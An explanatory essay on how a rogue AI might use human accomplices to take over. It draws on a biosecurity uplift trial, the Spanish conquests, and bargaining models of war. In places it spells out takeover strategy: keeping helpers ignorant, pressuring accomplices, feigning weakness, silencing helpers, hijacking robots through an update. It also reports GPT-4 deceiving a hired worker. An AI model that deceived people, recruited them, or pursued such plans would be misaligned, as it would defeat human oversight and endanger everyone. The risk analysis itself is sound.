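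Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a statistically significant difference. The models did appear to help with some of the work, since a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching someone do them.

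So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.6 times.

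The participants also had an easier job than real accomplices might. Hong and colleagues had already obtained the materials and set up the laboratory, and nobody had to combine the separate steps into a complete project. But an AI recruiting accomplices would not have to choose beginners.

The models' mistakes explain some of the failures. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later studied participants' exchanges with the AI. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they report that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

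Models have also improved at routine laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests how well they interpret raw data from 100 ordinary laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fall short in some areas. The tests do not measure whether a novice can carry out the physical steps, but a model that is better at interpreting failed experiments should give more useful advice. A new trial with 2026 models might well find a larger benefit than the first one did.

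Yudkowsky and Soares were making a claim about a superintelligence, so a trial of mid-2025 models cannot refute it. Their claim also doesn't require the human helpers to be novices. A trained technician could already do much of the work that most of the participants failed at, and would need far less help from the AI. But a technician would also be more likely to realise the work was dangerous and refuse to continue, which would give them some power over the AI. The AI could avoid this by using novices, but only if its advice were good enough to make them competent, and the best models in the summer of 2025 were well short of that.

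## What do conquests won with local allies show?

An AI that wanted to rule territory would need far more help than a laboratory technician could give. In the early sixteenth century, a few small groups of Europeans had a similar problem, and they solved it by recruiting the enemies of the states they attacked. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI might do the same. He gives three examples:

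- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he held the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him and later ruled through puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan the seizure of the main trading ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506. He had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

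Kokotajlo was answering people who think an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. None of these invaders was ever that strong. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen horses, steel armour or guns, but they still killed Spaniards, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had done this kind of thing before. His follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, notes that Pizarro interviewed Cortés in advance, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

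Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which an invader wins a small battle, attracts allies, and wins a bigger battle with their help. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman also compared AI takeover to the Spanish conquests. He said the Spaniards would have died in a direct fight against a whole empire, but their local victories made them a rallying point for groups that already resented the empire. Shulman thinks human factions pursuing their own interests could likewise carry out much of the subjugation of humanity.

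### How Cortés and Tlaxcala defeated the Aztecs

In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, the historian Ross Hassig (2016) puts Cortés's original force at about 450 men, a third of whom stayed on the coast. The rest marched inland in August 1519 and soon reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy that was slowly losing a long war against the Aztecs. In three weeks of fighting there, Cortés lost more than 45 men and nearly ran out of food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans would soon have destroyed his force if they had kept fighting.

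They offered him an alliance instead. Armies in central Mexico tried to break through the enemy's line and attack it from the side, but rarely managed to against opponents with the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horses could open gaps, and Tlaxcala had enough soldiers to exploit them. In October the allies went to Cholula, a neighbouring city that had recently sided with the Aztecs, and the Spaniards massacred its leaders. Hassig suspects that the Tlaxcalans prompted this, partly to test the Spaniards' loyalty.

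Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November. Within a week he had taken its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage, and he governed through him for nearly eight months. It helped that Cortés made most of his early moves while most men were working in the fields, because Mexican states raised their largest armies between the harvest and the spring planting.

In the spring of 1520, the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had disobeyed, sent an army to arrest him. Cortés defeated it, mostly through bribes and treachery, and took over its soldiers. While he was away, the Spaniards in the capital slaughtered thousands of unarmed people at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was soon trapped. He fled at midnight on 30 June, losing over 860 Spaniards and all his cannons. Fewer than 500 Spaniards escaped, all of them wounded.

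The Tlaxcalans took the Spaniards in and renewed the alliance, but on terms better for themselves. According to Hassig's *Xicotencatl*, they demanded a larger share of the gains, including rule over three cities. Meanwhile, the army from Cuba had brought smallpox, which killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year. The dead included Moctezuma's successor and the Tlaxcalan king who had argued hardest for the alliance.

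A claimant to the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, then joined the invaders and gave them a base near the capital. Tlaxcalans cut the timber for 13 ships to control the lake around the capital. The siege began in May 1521, and in August the besiegers captured the last Aztec ruler as he tried to escape by canoe. The table, based on Hassig's figures, shows how the army changed.

| Date | Event | Spaniards with Cortés | Local fighters with him |
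|---|---|---|---|
| August 1519 | March inland | about 300 | 40 to 50 |
| November 1519 | Entry into Tenochtitlan | about 250 | a few thousand |
| June 1520 | Return to Tenochtitlan | about 1,300 | at least 2,000 |
| May 1521 | Start of the siege | about 600 | 60,000 to 75,000 |

The Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the besieging army, and Hassig thinks that local leaders were probably in command of it.

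### Weapons, experience and politics

Cortés's success shows how far an outsider can get with unfamiliar weapons, relevant experience and divided opponents. It is not direct evidence of what a superintelligence could do, because Cortés was not a more intelligent kind of creature than Moctezuma. Kokotajlo suggests, plausibly, that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of experience in conquering anyone, but these conquests do not test that idea.

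Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards in Europe and the Caribbean for 20 years beforehand, they would have crushed Cortés and much larger later invasions. If experience mattered that much, people have some reason for hope, because they have watched AI develop from the start and have spent decades imagining how it might turn on them. But an AI trained on human writing would know far more about people than Cortés knew about the Aztecs.

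Historians give the Spaniards less of the credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. A Publishers Weekly review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects "a civil war between natives". In Hassig's account, the Tlaxcalans proposed the alliance, probably chose its first target and supplied most of the army.

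Hassig's account weakens Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés was an unusually cunning diplomat, but it makes the precedent more worrying. If it is right, an outsider with one very useful ability may not need much cunning to find allies, because a losing faction will come to it.

### Did disease do the work?

In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of the Spanish victories. Europeans had much more immunity to them than people in the Americas did. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war he exploited. Barnett concluded that people should worry about an AI creating pandemics.

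Kokotajlo replied that disease could not account for such a large mismatch. Even if an epidemic cut a society's strength by 90%, an invader who beat a society 10,000 times his size would still have overcome odds of 1,000 to one. Barnett objected that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A society that has lost 90% of its people has probably also lost its chain of command, and may hardly function.

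Mexico's losses during the war were closer to four in ten, and they fell on both sides. Smallpox reached the area around the capital 11 months after Cortés did, so it cannot explain how he got in or took control of Moctezuma. But it did strike before his final victory, and after his worst defeat, when he was driven out of the city. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquest, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at over 10% and possibly over 50%. That range seems fair, and it leaves open whether Cortés needed the epidemic.

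Kokotajlo also points out that no epidemic helped Afonso. However, Afonso captured ports and did not try to conquer whole empires. J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans came to dominate the seas by default, because the main land powers were largely indifferent to maritime war and trade. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, notes that Europeans gained mostly small footholds on the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo answers that Malacca, one of the ports Afonso captured, was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than he had.

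That makes Afonso's victories impressive, but the argument still lacks a case in which a small force conquered a large and healthy one. Both of the conquered empires had suffered an epidemic, and Afonso, who had no help from disease, did not take an empire.

### Failures, reinforcements and slow control

Famous conquests are also a biased sample. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell. Elsewhere, Europeans often did badly. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* reports that Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained almost nothing. In 1698 the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications.

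Kokotajlo doubts that luck explains three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades. He had predicted a third case before he looked for one and found Afonso. This is a weak test because he searched only for successes. Still, a low success rate would not be very reassuring if many AI systems had the chance to try and people could not recover from a single defeat.

Divisions among the defenders could also hinder an invader. A reader of the follow-up post noted that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs. An invader could command the Aztec empire by seizing Moctezuma, but the Maya had no single ruler whose capture would have given an invader control of them all.

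The conquistadors also had a homeland, and they received reinforcements. Cortés marched out against the army from Cuba with 266 men and came back with about 1,300. In the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, a reader commenting under KatjaGrace's post gave the Spaniards as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, but was wrong to say they had won without reinforcements. Kokotajlo is right that Spain never put its full strength into the war, but he allows that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to represent a powerful state for emperors to receive them at all. If Cortés had died in 1520, other Spaniards would probably have tried again. A rogue AI would have no country behind it, though if people defeated it, developers might build another.

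Another objection is that the Spaniards took a long time to really conquer these places. They mostly kept local rulers in charge and collected the same tribute as earlier empires. They did not secure Peru until 1572, and a reader of Kokotajlo's talk mentions that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. Kokotajlo replies that the important date is when the losers no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This is a good answer if takeover means losing control of the future, but it does not establish when that chance disappeared in Mexico or Peru.

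Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Shulman, raised a modern version of the objection, that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but could not stamp out an insurgency under the legal and ethical limits they accepted. An AI might accept no such limits, and it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones.

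No empire has ever covered the world, which is strange if each conquest makes the next one easier. When a reader raised this, Kokotajlo replied that larger empires are harder to hold together, partly because of distance and language. Copies of an AI would have less trouble with either.

### What became of the allies

Tlaxcala did better than most of its neighbours. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that its people argued for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, while helping Spain to conquer lands from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. To protect their position, they claimed they had always been loyal. An illustrated history that one of them took to the king of Spain shows them giving Cortés turkeys when he first arrived and leaves out the fighting.

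This was still little reward for supplying most of an army. The Spaniards broke their treaties, and their allies gradually became their subjects. Xicotencatl the Younger, the Tlaxcalan general who had fought Cortés in 1519, opposed the alliance, and Cortés hanged him for desertion just before the siege. Hassig doubts the official story, since other allies left during the war without punishment. By then Cortés had his ships, a second strong ally in Tetzcoco and most of Tlaxcala's army nearby, so he could do without a difficult partner.

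The Tlaxcalans had reason to expect better. Carballo explains that Mexican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's rulers treated the Spaniards as one more force in an old struggle, and Hassig says they learned "only too late" that Cortés was not interested in that struggle.

A government that sided with an AI could make the same mistake. Shulman imagines a rogue AI offering advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, such as North Korea, in return for server farms and workers to build robots. It could warn each country that another would take the deal if it refused. Patel hoped that no government would be that stupid, but Tlaxcala's rulers were not stupid. They were losing a war, and a few hundred hungry strangers must have looked much less dangerous than the Aztecs. Software running in a data centre under army guard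 might look just as manageable.

Fewer people should be willing to help an AI openly than the comparison with the Tlaxcalans suggests. In 1519 nobody thought of the peoples of Mexico as having a common interest against Spain, so the Tlaxcalans were not betraying their own side. People today do have an idea of humanity as a whole, and they have had plenty of warnings about AI.

Other differences favour the AI. Cortés needed tens of thousands of local soldiers, but an AI might need fewer allies if it could make each one much more effective. Shulman compares this with Iraq, where, as he recalls, better-aimed American weapons led to about 100 enemy casualties for every American one.

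The Spaniards still needed people after they had won. Patel observed that much of a conquered region's value is its population, and Tlaxcala was still providing Spain with soldiers decades later, which gave the Tlaxcalans something to bargain with. An AI that could run its own factories and robots would not need its human allies in this way. They would have to rely on its promises, and it might be unable to prove that it would keep them.

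## Would needing human helpers cancel the AI's advantage?

If an AI can't do without certain people, they have power over it. The crew of a power station can shut it down, a technician can go to the police, and a government that shelters the AI can keep demanding more in return. No matter how intelligent it was, an AI that had to satisfy all of them might end up sharing whatever it won, or never get started.

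Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argues for this objection in detail in the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He was responding to Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build an army of killer robots. Almost every developed country requires a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The AI would also need a large skilled workforce, and some of these people would work out what they were making and report it. The government would probably shut the factory down before the robot army was big enough to be dangerous.

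If the AI hid its factories on a remote Pacific island, it would have to build a port and an airport first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks winning a global war also takes heavy equipment, which needs bigger sites. He admits that a superintelligence might think of something he cannot, but even with a better plan, construction would still take time and human workers could still reveal the project.

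### Would someone expose the plan?

A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person who knows about a plan has a chance q of exposing it in any year, n people will keep it secret for an average of about

1/(nq)

years. With q at 1%, ten people would keep the secret for about ten years, but a thousand people would keep it for only about five weeks.

An AI could keep n small by dividing the work so that few people understood it. Governments have done this on a huge scale. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the public found out only after the United States had dropped one. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty it had joined in the 1970s. Western governments did not grasp the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

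Both secrets leaked, the first to Soviet spies during the war, but neither leak stopped the work. A rogue AI would find secrecy harder in one way, because the two governments could vet their workers and imprison anyone who talked, while the AI would start with no police. But the historical record probably overstates how often secrets leak, because it omits the ones that never came out.

Dividing up the work suits some projects better than others. One of Lee's readers imagined a rogue AI in control of an Amazon warehouse, where workers pick and pack items as the system directs. The AI could send out toy robots and drones, then use faked phone calls to persuade the recipients to assemble and release them. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how an AI would get from swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. He is right that the scheme leaves out most of the work. For example, nobody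 could build and run a tank factory without some of the workers knowing what they were making.

However, the AI might not need a secret factory. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Ordinary companies would build those robots openly, with permits, for their customers. The workers couldn't reveal the AI's plan to the police because they wouldn't know about it.

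Helpers who do ask questions may accept a false answer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to hire someone online to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to a loss of control over AI, and there is no consensus on the best warning signs. Someone who told the authorities that their employer might be an AI could struggle to find an official responsible for investigating.

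### Holding out for a share

An accomplice who stays loyal might still demand a large reward, but they can charge at most what the AI would lose by doing without them. If losing a particular engineer would cost the AI $10 million, the engineer can ask for almost that much. If another engineer would do the same job for $10,000, the price falls to about $10,000. The job's importance makes little difference to the price. Electricity is vital to a city, but individual power workers do not get rich from it, because the city can hire others.

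Anyone who knows the plan can also threaten to reveal it, whatever their skills. This gives an AI another reason to tell most of its helpers nothing about the plan, and to be generous to the few it has to trust, at least until it can silence them.

The people who make advanced computer chips may be the hardest to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this will remain true. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies could make a lot of money by training AI systems to do this work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn it by trial and error.

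If Cotra is right, an AI would not have to end its dependence on human workers itself, because employers would do that first for ordinary commercial reasons. Vermeer and colleagues warn that once robots do most repair work, a country that suddenly stops trusting its robots may not have enough trained people to restore its infrastructure. By then, people would be at least as dependent on the machines as the reverse.

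### Could everyone refuse to work?

An AI might replace any one engineer, but it could not yet replace humanity as a whole. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. If all of them stayed at home, power stations would fail, data centres would lose power, and the AIs would stop running, however intelligent they were.

The strikers would also harm themselves, because the same power stations supply hospitals, water pumps and homes. Everyone would benefit from a successful strike, but only the people who took part would risk losing their pay or being punished, so each person would have a reason to leave it to others. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein borrows an example of this problem from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty could overpower a man with six bullets but will fail if its members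 cannot coordinate. Goldstein uses the example to suggest that people could stop AIs from acting together, but it applies equally to human strikers.

Another of Lee's readers expects people to forget their political differences at the first sign of an AI acting against them, because humanity has not faced an outside threat like this since the sabre-toothed tiger. The Covid-19 pandemic gives some reason to doubt this. The virus threatened every country, yet governments competed for masks and vaccines, and their citizens argued bitterly about how serious the danger was. Unlike a virus, an AI could also reward the people who kept working and argue its own case.

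Some rulers have depended entirely on people they oppressed. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people did almost all the work and outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. The colonists still kept control for about a century, largely through terror. The enslaved people rose up in 1791 and eventually won. Their labour had given them no say in how the colony was run until they could organise. An AI that read everyone's messages would be better placed than the colonists to stop a revolt before it started.

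### The bargaining model of war

If a fight would be costly for both sides, they have good reason to make a deal instead. Goldstein analyses a possible war between AI and humanity with the bargaining model of war, which he takes mainly from the political scientist James Fearon. In the model, A and B want shares of a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the prize. On average, fighting is worth

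p(1 − d) to A, and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

These amounts add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole prize, so some division of the prize always gives both sides more than they expect from war. With even odds and 20% of the prize destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 0.4.

Wars happen anyway partly because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI because nobody has fought a war like this, test scores are weak evidence of an AI's military strength, and both sides might bluff. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so never consider that they could lose.

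A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about their odds of winning. It arises when one side will later be strong enough to break a deal and cannot prove it will not. Goldstein expects AI to have this problem because its capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, particularly if AI systems help improve themselves.

A simple example shows how this can lead to war. Humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. Fighting lowers each side's total payoff by 0.1. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.95 chance in the second.

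If humans fight at once, they have a 0.7 chance of winning both prizes, so they can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

The AI could try to prevent the war by giving humans the whole first prize, worth 1, and promising them a share of the second. But in the second period it could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it would break any promise that left it with less than that. Humans can therefore count on at most 0.15 in the second period, so the peaceful deal is worth at most 1.15 to them, which is less than they can expect from fighting.

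| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Best deal for humans that the AI would later honour | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| A deal both sides prefer to war, but the AI would later break | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The last row makes this a commitment problem. Humans would get the first prize and 0.4 of the second, and both sides would be better off than in a war. The AI might sincerely want this deal in the first period, but humans know the AI would gain by breaking the deal in the second period.

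A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If the AI's later chance of winning is p, the best deal it would honour is worth 2.1 − p to humans, which is more than 1.3 if p is below 0.8. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In the example, a limit could keep the peace even if it left the AI somewhat stronger than humanity.

Some deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. An AI that agreed to have one would become weaker and would have to trust people not to use it. If people agreed to remove an existing switch, they would have to trust the AI. Goldstein also sees no obvious compromise on whether an AI may improve itself, because even limited self-improvement would make it more powerful.

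The model assumes that humans can see the shift coming and act together. Israel did so in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. But the companies building AI might be making money from it, and many people would not believe it was dangerous. An AI that understood the model would also have a reason to look weak during the first period, so people might unknowingly pass up their better chance of winning.

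### Would accomplices trust the AI?

Human helpers face the same commitment problem. Their help makes the AI stronger, and once it is strong enough, it may have no reason to reward them, as the Tlaxcalans discovered after helping the Spaniards. People who foresee this might refuse to help.

Competition between possible accomplices weakens this protection. Put the value of a person's ordinary future at 1, and suppose the AI offers them a bonus b, paid in advance. If the AI wins, there is a chance r that it will take everything from everyone, including the people who helped it. If this person refuses, there is a chance s that somebody else does the job. Helping is then worth b + 1 − r, and refusing is worth 1 − sr, so the person gains by helping if

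b > r(1 − s).

If r is 0.5 and nobody else would help, the AI must offer a bonus worth half the person's future. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would help, a twentieth is enough. The AI therefore gains by convincing each person that others would help if they refused, whether or not this is true.

Many people would refuse a bonus for reasons of conscience, even if it were worth accepting under the formula. But people who do not know that they are helping an AI will not weigh the risk at all.

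Accomplices could try to protect themselves by keeping a way to disable the AI. For example, a government that hosted an AI's data centre could keep soldiers at the substation that powers it, ready to cut the electricity. This would work only while the AI had no other source of power. The AI would have a strong reason to find one, and the government might be helping it do so by letting it build more data centres and robots.

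### Reputation, law and rights

An AI that expected to need more helpers would have a reason to treat its current ones well. If it cheated its first ten accomplices and word got out, the eleventh would be much harder to recruit. Small, repeated deals would let it build a good reputation, as Salib and Goldstein note. But it would lose this reason to keep its word once it no longer needed people, which is when its accomplices would most need it to be honest. It might still care about its reputation with other AIs, if any remained strong enough to matter.

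Salib and Goldstein look to the law for a better solution. They argue that people and advanced AI would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The table shows their illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
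| AI leaves humans alone | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

Current law makes the dilemma worse, in their view. A company owns its AI, so it can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the authorities would help. The threat of punishment would not deter such an AI, because it already expects to be switched off. A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

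A right not to be deleted would not help much either. It would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so AIs could not rely on people to keep respecting it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, all of which companies already have. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and go to court if the buyer did not provide it. Unlike a peace treaty, each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, every trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won in a surprise attack.

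This calculation depends on the trades continuing. If each trade has a chance c of permanently ending the relationship, each side can expect a total of 3/c, which is more than 5,000 only if c is below 0.06%. Peace would therefore remain worthwhile up to a breakdown risk of about 20% a year with one trade a day, or about 3% a year with one a week. Salib and Goldstein chose their payoffs only for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that a side that expected the peace to fail soon would still do better to attack.

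A more serious weakness is that the game ends when one side wins. An AI with its own robots and factories could go on producing wealth after defeating humanity, and would lose only what people would have added. Salib and Goldstein think people will add something valuable for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI better than people at every job could gain by concentrating on what it did best and leaving other work to them. This is a good reason for an AI to trade with people, but not necessarily to leave them in control of their land and energy, which might be worth more to it than their work.

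Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI that is roughly as powerful as humanity's most dangerous groups, with wide margins in both directions. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Legal rights could therefore help keep the peace while an AI still depended on people, but would do much less after that. Those rights might also end the dependence sooner, since an AI that could own property and sign contracts could more easily rent data centres and hire staff.

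### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone and manage without people. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, a team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count disasters that left enough survivors to rebuild the species.

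They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places to target, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even attacks on the areas with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The researchers worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the researchers thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves, and the researchers could not determine whether it would succeed.

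RAND's researchers concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how an AI would help cause it.

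An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

1. The goal of causing human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive and keep working without human maintainers.

The last two conditions conflict. The AI would have to recruit people for a project that would kill them, and then manage without them while it tracked down the survivors. An AI that released a pathogen today would probably destroy itself long before it had killed everyone because, according to the study, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as a pandemic spread.

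Critics reply that the study sets the bar much too high, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The bombing was not the only reason, since Germany had already overrun much of the country, but nearly all the Dutch were still alive when they lost control of it. An AI that had taken control could also cause extinction later, taking as long as it needed. And a superintelligence might find methods that three researchers did not think of.

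The first of these replies matters most for the dependence objection. An AI would have to manage without human workers before it could exterminate people, but it could rule them while still relying on their work. After a takeover, it could force people to keep the power stations running, as occupying armies have often done. The study still gives a good reason to think an AI would keep people alive until it could replace them.

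### What would an AI need to do without people?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes that the milestone for complete independence is a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely if every human died. These AIs would have to run power stations, mine quartz and metals, purify silicon, make chips, and build and repair the robots that did this work. She thinks such a population is plausible within 5 to 10 years.

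As a rough estimate, if Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people means 30 million working 40 hours a week, 10 million robots could replace them by working 120 hours a week. If manufacturers shipped 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and doubled output every year, total shipments would pass 10 million in 2033. If output doubled only every two years, this would take until 2038. Both dates assume that the robots would be as capable as people and would rarely wear out.

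Lee doubts that such robots are close. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. Lee also remembers visiting Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed to work so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

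Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks robots are limited mainly by their software. She expects one general system to learn many physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. If she is right, the number of people an AI needs could fall quickly once the robots exist. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and paying a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper. If Lee is right, an AI running a mine in Chile would still need someone on site.

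In their debate, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee put the chance within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. They disagree partly about a route that needs no humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might direct biology research that produced tiny self-copying machines, and is reluctant to give this a very low probability. Lee suspects that it would take decades.

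An AI that only needed to survive for a few years could manage with far fewer people. Chips already in use would keep working for some time after the last chip factory closed, so a data centre with its own power supply and a store of spare parts might need no more than a few hundred staff. The AI could not grow much or replace its chips indefinitely, but it might last long enough to build up its robots.

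An AI might go through a stage, between today's dependence and full independence, when it needs some people but not their skills. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots replace people, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra thinks a few thousand workers might be enough if the AI also had millions of robots.

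The number of workers matters because an AI would find it hard to watch and feed tens of millions of people spread over many countries, and some of them would find ways to sabotage its machines, but a few thousand could live in one guarded town. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on willing or coerced helpers. Lee hopes that nobody would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, but people who got their food and electricity from the AI might have little choice.

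## How large must the gap in ability be to outweigh a gap in resources?

As long as an AI depends on people, its opponents control almost everything it needs. Nobody has measured how large a lead in ability would make up for that in a war, but chess players have measured something similar. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The missing pieces are a gap in resources and the difference in Elo ratings is a gap in ability, so the results show how large a rating lead makes up for the loss of particular pieces.

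### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 a blogger who plays chess casually ran a small experiment of this kind. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports a personal rating of about 1100, against an estimated 3549 for the program Stockfish 14. For a difference of 2,449 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(2449/400)),

or about one point in every 1.3 million ordinary games.

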